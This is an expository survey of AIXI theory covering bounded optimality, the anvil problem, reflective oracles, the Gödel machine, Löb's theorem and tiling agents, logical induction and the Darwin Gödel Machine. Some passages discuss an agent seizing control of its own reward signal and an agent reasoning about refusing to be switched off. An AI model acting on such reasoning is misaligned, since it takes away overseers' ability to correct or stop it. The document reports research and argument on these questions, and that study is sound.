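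The analogy gives a good idea of how much computation is needed. If each position has 30 legal moves and a game lasts 40 moves per side, there are 30^80 lines of play, or about 10^118. At one operation per line, the 5 × 10^26 operations of the largest published training run would be enough to cover every line through only the first 18 of the 80 turns.

Chess also shows how an ideal can help engineers who could never carry it out. In the perfect calculation, each side picks its best move given the other's best replies. A typical chess program follows this outline but stops after a limited number of moves and estimates who is ahead. MC-AIXI-CTW similarly approximates AIXI's planning by sampling a few futures up to a short horizon. In both cases, programmers take the outline from the ideal but have to find the estimates and shortcuts that make it work.

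AIXI differs from a perfect chess computer in three ways. A chess computer is given the rules and only has to plan, while AIXI has to infer the rules from its observations. Perfect chess would take a finite calculation, however long, but AIXI's inference is incomputable. Finally, every chess position is objectively a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play, whereas two versions of AIXI with different universal machines can select different actions as best, and no further calculation would show that one of them is wrong. Computers have worked out perfect play for chess endings with only a few pieces, so people can check a program's moves against it. The nearest equivalent for AIXI is a small class of hypotheses, such as suffix trees, for which people can calculate the exact Bayesian answer.

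### New ideas or better approximations?

Some critics say that any computable approximation to AIXI amounts to an exponential search. They think that if a general AI ever works, it will be because of ideas that nobody found by brute force. AIXI is the best possible agent by definition, so one could call every successful system an approximation to it, but that label would not help anyone build such a system.

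AIXI's defenders doubt that a universal problem solver could avoid exponential search in the worst case. Some problems may have no faster solution, and a method that handles every problem has to handle those too. They add that giving up on a problem because its worst case is hard would be foolish, since many individual cases are easy.

The critics can agree with that and still reject AIXI as a blueprint. A delivery van can visit 20 stops in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders. Planning software doesn't compare them all. It uses the fact that nearby stops usually belong together to find a good route, even if a slightly shorter one exists. The defenders would say that an approximation to AIXI does the same, but programmers learn this fact by studying delivery routes, and nothing in AIXI's formula would lead them to it.

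If one-way functions exist, no efficient predictor can be fully universal, so AIXI's defenders are right that it is unfair to blame AIXI for the computation that universal prediction requires. But the critics are right about engineering, and Genewein and colleagues largely agree with them. They write that simply giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually all domains beyond toy problems, that AI has advanced through better ways of narrowing the search, and that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

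Genewein and colleagues see a rough recipe in AIXI. Developers can train a large network to predict data from as many sources as possible, then add planning. This resembles AIXI's combination of universal prediction and search over futures, and Genewein and colleagues think it gives some support to the idea that current methods could go a long way. They call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. The recipe is also so general that someone who had never heard of AIXI could decide to combine a good predictor with a planner.

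### Intelligence with limited resources

A deeper objection is that AIXI idealizes the wrong thing. Pei Wang, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as adaptation under insufficient knowledge and resources. AIXI starts with insufficient knowledge, so it meets half of this definition. But it has unlimited computing resources, and in its model the environment pauses between cycles for as long as the agent needs. A doctor with six patients and ten minutes has to decide which questions to leave unanswered. AIXI never faces such a choice, so the theory doesn't describe how to make one.

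AIXI leaves out the limits on computation, so it can still help with questions where those limits don't matter much, such as how much data a learner needs, but it is little help with questions about what to compute first. Similarly, physicists can learn a lot about falling objects by ignoring air resistance, but an engineer designing a parachute can't ignore it.

Russell and Subramanian's idea of bounded optimality, from 1995, puts the limits into the standard itself. It asks for the best program that a given machine can run. For a machine M, that is the program p with the largest V(p, M), the expected reward when M runs p in the environments it will face. Suppose a robot has three candidate programs and gets nothing if it hasn't chosen an action in time:

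| Program | Steps per decision | Reward with a limit of 1,000 steps | Reward with a limit of 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare every plan | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Compare three promising plans | 900 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Follow a rule of thumb | 50 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Neither machine should compare every plan, even though doing so would find the best action. The faster machine should compare three plans, and the slower one should follow the rule of thumb. AIXI's standard defines the best action without accounting for how long the agent takes to find it. Bounded optimality includes the program's thinking time, so a program that makes a quick guess can be the correct design.

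The difference matters for AIXItl because it takes far longer per cycle than the agents it is meant to outperform, so it would be ruled out on a machine with their time limit.

Bounded optimality still requires a search for a good program, and a machine with only 1,000 bytes of memory can hold about 10^2408 different ones. But the designers can do that search before the machine has to act, much as training a network moves computation to an earlier stage. They also have to decide which environments to include and how much weight to give each. They could use the universal prior for this, which would keep AIXI's average over environments while comparing only programs that a real machine can run. The Legg–Hutter score can therefore withstand the objection about resources better than AIXI can as a design.

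### Does knowing AIXI help predict AI progress?

A good theory of intelligence might also help people forecast what AI systems will be able to do. The experience of Cole Wyeth suggests caution. Wyeth, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, is a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo whom Hutter advises. In early 2025 he published a theory of what scaling up language models could achieve. He argued that intelligence consists of several distinct functions, that some would probably need new insights, and that the natural guess was that reaching human level would take decades.

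Within a year, Wyeth wrote that he had underestimated how far reasoning models could go, and that expertise in AIXI might help less with such predictions than direct experience with the models. He has since marked the original post as one he no longer endorses.

This is one researcher's record, and his forecast drew on the history of deep learning as well as on theory, so it doesn't refute AIXI's mathematics. It is still notable evidence, because he had every reason to find the theory useful. It also fits the theory's content, since AIXI's definition describes the result of unlimited computation and doesn't specify how much ability a particular training method gains from a given amount of it, which a forecaster needs to know.

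### Exploratory engineering

Muehlhauser and Hibbard defend the study of AIXI without claiming that it will lead to a working design, and they acknowledge that some experts see no route from AIXI approximations to human-level AI. They appeal to what the engineer Eric Drexler called exploratory engineering, or working out what known physical laws would allow before anyone has the tools to build it. For example, the physicist Richard Feynman argued in 1959 that physics allows people to write all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area.

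Muehlhauser and Hibbard admit that they are stretching the term. AIXI itself doesn't qualify because nobody could ever build it, so they rely on variants that a computer with finite resources could run in principle. They hope to gain foresight, because a proof about every agent of a certain kind also covers agents that nobody has built yet, whereas engineers can test a system or verify its code only once it exists. They cite computer scientist Butler Lampson, who used theoretical models in 1973 to identify the confinement problem, the difficulty of stopping a program from leaking the data it handles. Security researchers then worked on the problem. Studies of AIXI-like agents have similarly raised the possibility that a capable agent would seize control of its own reward signal.

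The step from theory to practice is weaker here than in physics, where the laws of motion apply to rockets of any design. A theorem about AIXI-like agents applies only to agents that satisfy its assumptions, most importantly that the agent plans to maximize reward. AIXI Labs, a safety organization that Wyeth helped start in July 2026, bets that agents that keep learning over long periods will come to resemble some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. Its founders say this claim needs a more rigorous basis.

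A commenter on their announcement thought theorists could probably define a series of agents that converge to something like AIXI, but saw little reason to expect the systems that companies train to do so. Developers use reward as a signal to shape behaviour, and they keep the training methods that shape it well, whereas AIXI treats reward as the goal itself. If developers go on selecting systems that respond to the intended signal, they may end up with agents quite unlike AIXI.

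Wyeth (2026), in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, accepts part of this criticism. AIXI has a separate predictor and planner, so a researcher can think about inspecting or changing either one. A language model gives explicit probabilities after its first stage of training, but further training with rewards produces behaviour without a separate planner to examine. The AIXI picture may therefore overstate how much of a real system researchers can see. A reader objected that AIXI has its goal by definition, while a trained network might learn a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. Wyeth replied that a system trained on enough varied tasks might come to pursue reward, but said he was confused about parts of the question.

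Another argument for the simple model is that a safety problem nobody can solve with unlimited computing power will surely be harder with a limited amount. This is true of some problems, such as stating precisely what goals an agent should have, but not all, because a weak agent may be unable to find a loophole that an ideal one would exploit. For example, a game-playing program that can't tamper with its score can raise it only by playing the game.

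Despite these objections, the theorems are still useful as hypotheses to test. AIXI Labs plans to analyse idealized agents and then check the results on agents built from language models. Researchers can also learn from failed predictions. If an AIXI-like agent would tamper with its reward in some situation but a trained agent doesn't, they can investigate whether the trained agent has a different goal or just hasn't found the opportunity.

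## Can an AIXI-like agent reason about itself?

None of AIXI's hypotheses describes AIXI's own computation, and its definition includes no way to evaluate a rewritten version of itself. Theorists have found partial solutions to both problems, but so far none has reduced the computation that inference requires.

### Why AIXI has no hypothesis about itself

AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable hypotheses, so it can't exactly represent itself or an equally capable rival. If two AIXIs played rock-paper-scissors, each would have to model the other as a partly random process. They might still predict each other fairly well, but Solomonoff's error bound wouldn't guarantee it.

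AIXItl has the same problem, although it is an ordinary program. It considers programs that run for at most t steps per cycle, but needs about t × 2^l steps itself. With l set to 20, AIXItl runs about a million times longer than any program it considers. Raising the limits doesn't help, because AIXItl's own running time rises with them.

People don't have complete models of their own brains either, yet most can look after themselves. The missing hypothesis matters only if its absence would lead an agent to act badly.

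### The anvil problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in a blog comment that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head just to see what happened. In AIXI's formula, the agent keeps choosing the best action in every cycle up to its horizon. There, an anvil can change the agent's observations and rewards, but it can't stop the agent from choosing.

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, developed this into a general criticism. Every learner makes some mistakes out of ignorance, which more data can correct. Bensinger argues that AIXI would also make mistakes that no amount of data could correct, because its prior is wrong for an agent that is part of the world.

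Death is the clearest case. Suppose program A predicts everything the agent has observed so far, and program B makes the same predictions but stops for good when an anvil lands on the agent's computer. B needs extra instructions, and if they take 20 bits, B starts with about a millionth of A's weight. The two programs agree until an anvil lands, so the ratio stays the same until then, and afterwards the agent can no longer learn anything. If A and B are the only hypotheses, AIXI will drop the anvil as soon as it expects the experiment to gain it more than about a millionth of its future reward.

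Wyeth objected, in a comment on Bensinger's post, that the standard AIXI does consider histories that end. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, like the earlier one that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and such a program could sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis. An AIXI specialist who replied to Bensinger anonymously thought it didn't matter whether AIXI considers histories that end, because it considers many programs that predict a black screen and the lowest possible reward forever after the anvil, and these would lead to the same decision.

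The specialist added that any learner might drop an anvil on itself before it knew better. Children do similar things, and one reader of Bensinger's post wrote that his own children would have been maimed or killed long ago without supervision. People also have pain, which warns them early. Designers could lower AIXI's reward whenever its body was at risk, and it would learn to avoid such situations long before it had a good model of its body.

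Another reader proposed a case in which AIXI could learn about destruction from experience. The agent runs on several machines that are in different cities and share their data. When one is destroyed, the agent loses its camera and arms in that city. After a few losses, it can use ordinary induction to expect the same for the remaining machines. Someone asked why the agent would mind. The answer was that it would mind to the extent that the losses made its goals harder to reach, and that even an agent with a perfect understanding of itself would have no other reason to mind.

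Bensinger accepted that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a concept of death and eventually formed one. He doubted that it would. AIXI might discover a computer whose outputs always matched its own choices, but it would see that computer as a useful tool and might experiment on it too freely. He worried most about changes unlike anything the agent had observed before.

Wyeth reports in the same discussion that Hutter thinks the anvil problem will not matter in practice. An agent with a camera can see its own hand holding a pen, and it will form a model of its hardware from such observations, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions.

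### Learning from interference

Wyeth later worked on that exception. Suppose engineers attach electrodes to the computer that runs AIXI and, for ten cycles, make the robot reach right whenever AIXI has chosen left. The natural version of AIXI records the actions that reached the environment, so it records "right" for those cycles. The arm moved right, as it always does after that action, so nothing looks odd. Wyeth compares this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. The new player learns nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's poor moves.

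His alternative version ignores the record. It uses only its observations and rewards to work out what it would have chosen in each cycle, and assumes that it chose that. For the ten cycles, it assumes it chose "left" but observes that its arm moved right, so it learns that electrodes interfere with its choices. If it has learned from harmless tampering how such interference depends on its computer's physical state, it can predict that an anvil would interfere permanently.

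Wyeth proves that, under any computable interference of this kind, the altered agent does as well as an ordinary AIXI would if the interference were one of the rules of its environment. After t cycles, the extra calculation makes the agent's guesses take about t times as long to settle. Extending the theorem to anvils takes an informal argument, which requires engineers to carry out the harmless tampering first. The argument also works better for damage than for improvement, because an agent may be able to predict what it would do with less computing power but can't simulate a version of itself that is ten times more capable.

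Nobody has proved either that AIXI would destroy itself or that it would learn not to, so the early claim that it is bound to drop an anvil on itself was too strong. A designer still couldn't rely on AIXI's definition to keep it from harming itself while experimenting, and would have to plan its training carefully.

### Two games that AIXItl loses

Soares made a different objection in 2014 that doesn't depend on what the agent has had time to learn. In his first game, a robot called Rob runs AIXItl and carries cargo worth $1. A second robot, Omega, offers to swap it for cargo worth $100. Before the swap, Omega reads the first eight registers of Rob's memory, and it goes ahead only if they contain simple code that is certain to hand over Rob's cargo. AIXItl controls what Rob does but can't rewrite the program that Rob runs, so it never gets the $100, however often the game repeats. A short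 program written for this game gets it every time.

The second game involves heat. These are the payoffs:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rob cooperates | Rob 2, Omega 2 | Rob 1, Omega 1 |
| Rob exploits | Rob 3, Omega 0 | Rob 1, Omega 1 |

Rob can exploit Omega only after a long calculation, which warms his processor. Omega measures the temperature and defects if Rob is warm. The best Rob can do is stay cool, cooperate and get 2. But AIXItl runs an enormous number of programs in every cycle, whatever action it chooses, so Rob is always warm and gets 1.

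One remedy is to connect AIXItl's output to its own program memory. Soares objected that the result would no longer be AIXItl after the first change, so no theorem about AIXItl would apply to it, and that it could easily overwrite itself with something useless. One reader instead suggested a wrapper in which AIXItl writes a program, the robot runs that program until it finishes, and a backup then restores AIXItl. This machine can rewrite its own code, but a designer has to think of the wrapper in advance, and AIXItl does not model its dependence on the backup.

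Defenders also pointed out that people can't stop their brains from giving off heat. This is true, but a poor defence of a supposed ideal. Soares's games show that AIXItl can't be assumed to outperform agents with the same limits once the environment can respond to how an agent computes as well as to what it does. Ordinary software often runs in such environments, since other programs can time it and sometimes read its code.

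### Reflective oracles

An agent could represent itself if its hypotheses were as powerful as it is. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) showed how to achieve this with a reflective oracle, which AIQI also relies on. The oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Each question is whether a given program T, which may flip coins, outputs 1 with a probability greater than a given number p.

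This seems to invite contradiction. Let T ask the oracle whether T itself outputs 1 with a probability greater than ½, and then do the opposite, printing 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. Neither a firm yes nor a firm no can be right. The way out is that the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p:

| Chance that the oracle answers yes | Chance that T outputs 1 | Correct answer |
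| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | no |
| 70% | 30% | no |
| 50% | 50% | either, so a random answer is allowed |
| 30% | 70% | yes |
| 0% | 100% | yes |

Only the middle row is consistent. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains, the oracle may also randomize when a program never finishes.

No program can replace the oracle. If a program could calculate the oracle's probability of answering yes, T could run it instead of querying the oracle, then print 0 if the probability was at least ½ and 1 otherwise. T would then use no randomness, so the oracle would have to give one answer about T's output with probability 1, and that answer would be wrong.

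Suppose AIXI's hypotheses are all the programs that can consult a reflective oracle. The agent can then choose between two actions by asking the oracle which brings more expected reward, and accepting a random answer if they are tied. Its policy is now a program of the same kind as its hypotheses, so it can consider worlds that contain itself or several agents like it. Fallenstein and colleagues showed that players who reason about one another through the same oracle end up in a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, each player would choose each move a third of the time.

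That result covers players who already know the game. Learning agents have a harder task because their opponents are learning too. In practice, programmers often use fictitious play, in which each player counts the opponent's past moves and plays the best response to those frequencies. This takes little computation, but Leike notes in his thesis that it may never converge. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that agents with a reflective oracle can learn to play close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable game without knowing its rules. Their agents pick one hypothesis at random, according to its posterior probability, and act on it for a while. Agents that simply maximize expected reward may explore too little for the proof to work.

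There is more than one reflective oracle, and nothing singles out a best one. If T asks the same question as before but prints 1 after a yes and 0 after a no, an oracle that always answers yes and one that always answers no are both consistent. Two drivers face a similar choice when they can both keep left or both keep right. Agents that consult different oracles could fail to coordinate.

Leike's thesis proves that a limit computable reflective oracle exists. In 2025 Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor used this construction to describe a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. They showed that computation can approximate this class arbitrarily closely. Neither result bounds how long the approximation would take.

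### Agents that predict their own actions

A reflective oracle puts agents like AIXI among the hypotheses, but each hypothesis still takes AIXI's own next action as an outside input. Meulemans and colleagues removed that separation in their 2025 work on embedded universal predictors. Their agent uses one mixture of programs, whereas Self-AIXI uses two. Each program generates a whole history, including the agent's actions. The agent is uncertain about what it will do, and it treats its action as evidence about the kind of world it is in.

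Whether an agent regards its action as separate from the rest of the world can change how it behaves towards similar agents. Consider the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the other player runs much the same program and will make the same choice, whichever it is. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, while defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, so the agent cooperates. An agent that regards its action as separate defects, because defecting scores higher whatever the other player does.

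The reasoning is controversial among decision theorists, because an action can be evidence of something it doesn't cause. Someone who reasoned this way might skip a medical appointment because people who see doctors are more often ill. The universal version of the agent also needs a reflective oracle and has to predict its own actions as well as everything else, so it is no easier to compute than AIXI.

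### The Gödel machine

An agent that has a model of itself still needs a way to decide whether to replace itself. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the best-known design for an agent that makes such decisions by proof. *AI reflection problem*, a LessWrong discussion prompted by a 2011 talk by Yudkowsky, describes how it works. The machine runs an initial program, which need not be a good one, while it searches through proofs. When it finds a proof that replacing its entire code would bring more expected utility than keeping it, it replaces the code. The new code can include a new proof search.

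The value of keeping the present program includes the value of any rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose the present program earns 10 a day, 100 days remain, and the machine finds a rewrite that would earn 12 a day, or 1,200 in total. If another 30 days of search would find a rewrite that earns 20 a day, waiting would earn 30 × 10 + 70 × 20 = 1,700, so the machine should not accept the first rewrite. To accept any rewrite, the machine has to prove that waiting is no better, which requires reasoning about what its own proof search would find.

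One participant in *AI reflection problem* concluded that the machine's first rewrite would probably look like a jump straight to the best strategy, and asked whether the search would ever find one. It would in simple cases. For example, if pressing a lever brings the highest possible reward, the machine can easily prove that a program that always presses the lever is as good as any. But the search may never end if the best strategy is incomputable or can't be proved optimal from the machine's axioms.

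Requiring proof also rules out a lot of sensible behaviour. Another participant noted that the machine couldn't even tentatively rely on RSA, a standard encryption method, because nobody has proved that it is secure. The machine's search through proofs also takes an amount of computation exponential in their length, as AIXItl's does.

### Löb's theorem

The Gödel machine has to reason about what it would prove later, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits such reasoning. Let T be a consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic. We would like T to contain a proof, for every statement P, of "if P is provable in T, then P is true". Löb's theorem is that T can prove this sentence for a particular P only if it can prove P outright. The argument takes five steps:

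1. Through a standard construction, T has a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P".
2. If S is provable, so is "S is provable", because T can check the proof. Putting these together gives a proof of P. T can follow this argument, so it proves "if S is provable, then P is provable".
3. Assume that T proves "if P is provable, then P". Combined with step 2, this gives "if S is provable, then P".
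4. That sentence is equivalent to S, so T has proved S.
5. T can check this proof, so it also proves "S is provable". By step 3, it proves P.

Now suppose agent 1 will build agent 2 only if it can prove that everything agent 2 does will be safe. Both agents use T, and agent 2 takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe. Agent 1 would like to argue that T proves each of agent 2's actions safe, that whatever T proves safe is safe, and that agent 2 is therefore safe. For the second step, T must prove "if T proves that action b is safe, then b is safe" for every action b that agent 2 might take. By Löb's theorem, T can prove all of these sentences only if it proves that every such action is safe, including flooding a reactor. So agent 1 either refuses to build agent 2 or uses a system that would approve anything.

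LessWrong's reference entry *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. "Tiling" refers to an agent that builds another of the same design, which builds another, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Agent 1 can verify a single action by checking agent 2's proof, but it has to give its approval before it knows which proofs agent 2 will find. This is normal when the successor is more capable. A chess player can be confident that a stronger program will win without knowing which moves it will make. If the player could predict every move, the program would be unnecessary. The problem of approving a successor without knowing its reasoning in advance is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

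Agent 1 can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. If Agent 1 uses T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, it can trust an agent that uses T alone. But that agent can trust only agents that use systems weaker than T. An agent that starts with five layers of such axioms on top of T can approve a chain of five successors, each with one fewer layer than the one before, until the fifth has only T.

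### Keeping the proof checker fixed

Some designs avoid the obstacle by limiting what the agent may change. In *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, a mailing-list thread, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested isolating changes to the Gödel machine's proof checker from changes to the rest of it. The cryptographer Wei Dai replied that this was unnecessary, because one could choose the axioms so that the only way to prove a new checker worthwhile was to prove that it accepted exactly the same proofs as the old one, but faster.

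This handles part of the problem. If two checkers accept the same proofs, the machine doesn't have to show that either is right, because any mistake the new one makes, the old one would have made too. Yudkowsky asked which axioms would be enough. He could imagine proofs like the one for alpha-beta search, a shortcut that lets chess programs skip some lines of play and provably find the same move as the full search. But proving that a shortcut *probably* helps, because it works often but not always, seemed to him a new class of problem, and he knew of no formal system for it.

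Wei Dai conceded that his machine would miss many improvements and could never fix a mistake in its axioms, such as a carelessly written utility function. Yudkowsky replied that this was "the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell".

People were still arguing over the proposal years later. A participant in *AI reflection problem* argued that it would let an agent copy its proof checker but not its decision rule, since the agent would have to assume its own consistency to call the copy's decisions good. Others answered that an agent only needs to compare expected utilities and that consistency is irrelevant. The first participant also noticed that, oddly, the Gödel machine might accept a new program as a rewrite of itself but refuse to build a separate robot that ran the same program, because only the rewrite benefits from a direct comparison with the old code.

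A simpler design from the same discussion uses two programs. The object-level program O acts in the world and at first does nothing. The meta-level program M holds the prior and the utility function and searches through proofs. When M finds a proof that another program O′ would achieve higher expected utility than O, it replaces O with O′. M never changes. The design's inventor argued that keeping M fixed loses little, since a fully self-modifying machine might take a century to find its first rewrite, and M could use the same century to find an O that modifies itself.

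M can find many ordinary improvements without running into Löb's theorem. The obstacle returns if O′ is itself an agent that acts on proofs in M's system, because M would then have to trust those proofs in advance. The design also treats M as if it were outside the world. The design's inventor admitted that O might accidentally destroy M's hardware with its mining claws. If M accounts for what O could do to it, it has to reason about changes to itself after all. Running M also takes as much computation as the Gödel machine's proof search.

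The idea still has supporters. A reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski's post about research on tiling agents, preferred to assume that the learning algorithm has a fixed meta level and let everything below it become powerful. The reader thought this might make it easier to argue that the system ends up with good properties.

### Partial remedies

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formally described the obstacle in 2013. They wanted proofs because small risks add up over many changes. If each of 100 self-modifications had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. One critic replied that statistical methods can also give extremely low bounds on the probability of failure, such as one in 10^100, and asked why those would not be enough.

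One of their remedies, which Benja Fallenstein devised, replaces the shrinking stack of systems with one system that contains an unspecified number, κ. An agent proves that its plan is safe for κ steps and trusts a successor for κ − 1 steps. Because κ never gets a specific value, the successor and every later agent can use exactly the same system as the first. However, the agents can only prove that things go well for some finite but unspecified number of steps.

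A system that trusts itself too freely has the opposite problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. An agent has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. It reasons that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't need to press it now. Each successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

In comments on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper*, Soares's guide to this work, a reader proposed that agent 1 could verify that agent 2 acts only on proofs of safety in T and builds only successors with the same restrictions. The agents could then never improve their basic logic, and the reader wondered whether that was too great a limitation. The proposal also leaves open whether every action proved safe in T is in fact safe, which agent 1 can't prove.

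The remedies apply to agents that act on proofs and can search for them without a time limit. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had only a crude extension to uncertain environments, and they left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should judge its successors.

Several critics doubted that a practical AI would ever meet the obstacle, because no practical AI would insist on proofs. Defenders replied with the example of an agent that is offered $10 to let itself be switched off for good. To refuse, the agent must expect its later decisions to be worth more than $10, so it needs some grounds for trusting its future reasoning. This is as true of an agent that uses probabilities as of one that uses proofs. Probabilities weaken the impossibility results, but in 2013 nobody had shown that a probabilistic agent could have the trust it needed. The critics still had a fair point, since evolution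 produced people who make plans and mostly trust their later judgement without having solved the problem in logic.

### Logical induction

The Gödel machine averages over possible states of the world, but not over the possible answers to a mathematical question, so it can't assign a 90% probability to Goldbach's conjecture. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced logical induction, an algorithm that does assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time.

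The algorithm works like a betting market. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and its price is the statement's current probability. If a share in a statement costs 0.4 and a share in its negation costs 0.5, a trader can buy both for 0.9 and is certain to get 1 back. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. One consequence is that the price of "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7" should be about 0.1 long before anyone can calculate the digit, unless there is a quick way to predict such digits.

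The market can also price statements about itself. For example, the statement "today's price of this statement is below ½" is true and worth buying at any price below ½, but false and worth selling at any price above it. The price ends up so close to ½ that traders can't exploit the difference. The reflective oracle handled its awkward query in much the same way, with a probability exactly at the borderline.

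Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner comes to trust its own later beliefs. In rough form:

P_today(φ, given that P_later(φ) > 0.9) is at least about 0.9

for any mathematical statement φ that it can easily write down, and similarly for other numbers than 0.9. A proof-based agent would need to be certain that whatever it later proves is true, which Löb's theorem forbids. The logical inductor trusts its later self only approximately, and only after it has been running for long enough. It also becomes confident that its axioms will lead to no contradiction within any given large number of steps, although it can't prove that they never will.

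The result covers the later beliefs of a reasoner that keeps running the same algorithm. It doesn't cover a successor with a different program, and it doesn't specify how an agent should act on its beliefs. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that a system could have almost exact knowledge of its own probabilities, but their construction was incomputable. Logical induction is computable, which is a large step forward, but it is still far too slow to use because the published algorithm finds each day's prices by trying one list of candidate prices after another. There is also no practical estimate of how soon the prices become good.

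### Does any of this make inference cheaper?

Reflective oracles make inference harder. They let an agent consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself, but it must then also weigh hypotheses whose programs consult the oracle, which is incomputable. Embedded predictors have the same difficulty. The remedies for the Löbian obstacle make prediction neither harder nor easier, since they concern which successors an agent may approve and not how the agent or its successors learn from data.

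A Gödel machine could in principle discover a better method of inference and adopt it. It could accept context-tree weighting, for example, because the method's few small updates provably give exactly the same average as visiting every tree. But the machine would have to find both the method and the proof by searching, whereas people found context-tree weighting by studying the structure of the trees. Training a neural network is a more useful shortcut for speech or images, but nobody can prove in advance that it will work on a given problem, so developers of self-modifying systems have mostly replaced proofs with tests.

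Logical induction comes closest, because it is itself a theory of inference with limited computation. An agent that could guess the output of a long program without running it would avoid much of AIXItl's work. The theory defines good guesses of this kind and includes a proof that an algorithm can eventually make them. The algorithm does this by pitting more and more trading strategies against one another. It has no way to determine which strategies are worth including, so a fast version would first need a way to narrow the search.

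## Would better reflection or better inference give a working agent sooner?

Better inference has been the faster route so far. The AI systems that now write software and help with research were developed from trained neural networks, without anyone first solving the formal problems of reflection. But these systems often check their own work, and some rewrite parts of their own code, so informal reflection may have contributed to their success.

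### The argument from 2011

The participants in *AI reflection problem* made this comparison in November 2011. One of them thought that closing either of two gaps would make general AI easier to build without making safe AI much easier. The gaps were AIXI's inability to represent itself as part of the world and the difficulty of trusting one's own proofs.

One respondent questioned whether solving reflection would make general AI much easier. A designer with a good reflective decision theory (an account of how an agent should choose when its own reasoning is part of the situation) would still need something more efficient than "an AIXI-style brute force algorithm". Someone who could do inference well, however, might get a working AI without solving reflection, though its goals would be harder to understand.

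The reply relies on three premises:

1. A working general agent needs inference that it can afford.
2. A theory of reflection would not supply that inference.
3. Affordable inference might be enough for a working agent, even if reflection remains unsolved.

A working agent clearly needs inference that is practical to compute. A factory robot can weld the same seam all day from stored instructions, but only because its designers worked out in advance what it would encounter. A general agent meets too many situations for its designers to do that, so it has to learn. Amortized inference moves most of the computation into training, so the agent doesn't have to do all its learning while it operates. The reply asked for a more efficient "framework" for inference, which suggests a theory, but researchers instead found a training method that works without a proof that it should.

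It is less clear whether a theory of reflection could supply inference, because the two problems overlap. According to another comment in the discussion, an algorithm that could estimate the probability of Goldbach's conjecture would be significant progress towards general AI. A self-modifying agent needs such estimates when it can't finish a proof about its own code. Logical induction is a theory of how to make them, but its algorithm is still far too slow to use.

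The last premise is only that good inference "might" be enough. A predictor isn't yet an agent. Even if a model could predict perfectly whether any change to a program would fix a bug, something would still have to propose changes, keep track of the ones already tried and decide when to stop. Ordinary software can do much of this, but how well it does so can matter a lot.

### Why a self-improver may never start

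The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile, was supposed to get better inference through reflection. It could start by running AIXItl and then speed up its own proof search, so that each improvement made the next one easier to find. But it has to find the first improvement with its initial proof search.

Suppose the machine checks a billion candidate proofs per second. One rewrite would make the search a thousand times faster, and its shortest proof is 80 bits long. A further rewrite has a proof of 85 bits. Checking every 80-bit string takes about 38 million years. Checking every 85-bit string at the new speed then takes about 1.2 million years. Self-improvement speeds up the search here, but only after nearly all the waiting is over. If the first proof were 40 bits long, the machine would find it in about 18 minutes.

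A machine that doesn't require proof risks wrecking itself. Soares gave this warning about an AIXItl that could overwrite its own program. One reader of *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, his post with the two robot games, attributed the danger to the lack of a good initial model of self-modification, and added that any agent that starts without detailed information about its environment would have the same problem. Unlike a robot that drops a cup, a program that has deleted its own learning code can't learn from the mistake.

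Good inference at the start reduces both difficulties. An agent that can guess which changes are promising needs to try fewer changes and can avoid those that would probably break it.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes between proving that a rewrite raises an agent's utility and proving that the agent can now decide questions beyond its resources. A program that rewrites itself is still a program, so even a Gödel machine that starts well could only become a better approximation of AIXI, which is incomputable.

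### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. They argue that in practice nobody can prove that a change to an AI system will help. A new testing tool, for instance, might help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another. Their system, known as the DGM, starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a trained language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeats four steps:

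1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Give the parent the logs of its own test results and ask it to propose a new feature for itself.
3. Have the parent write that feature into its code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

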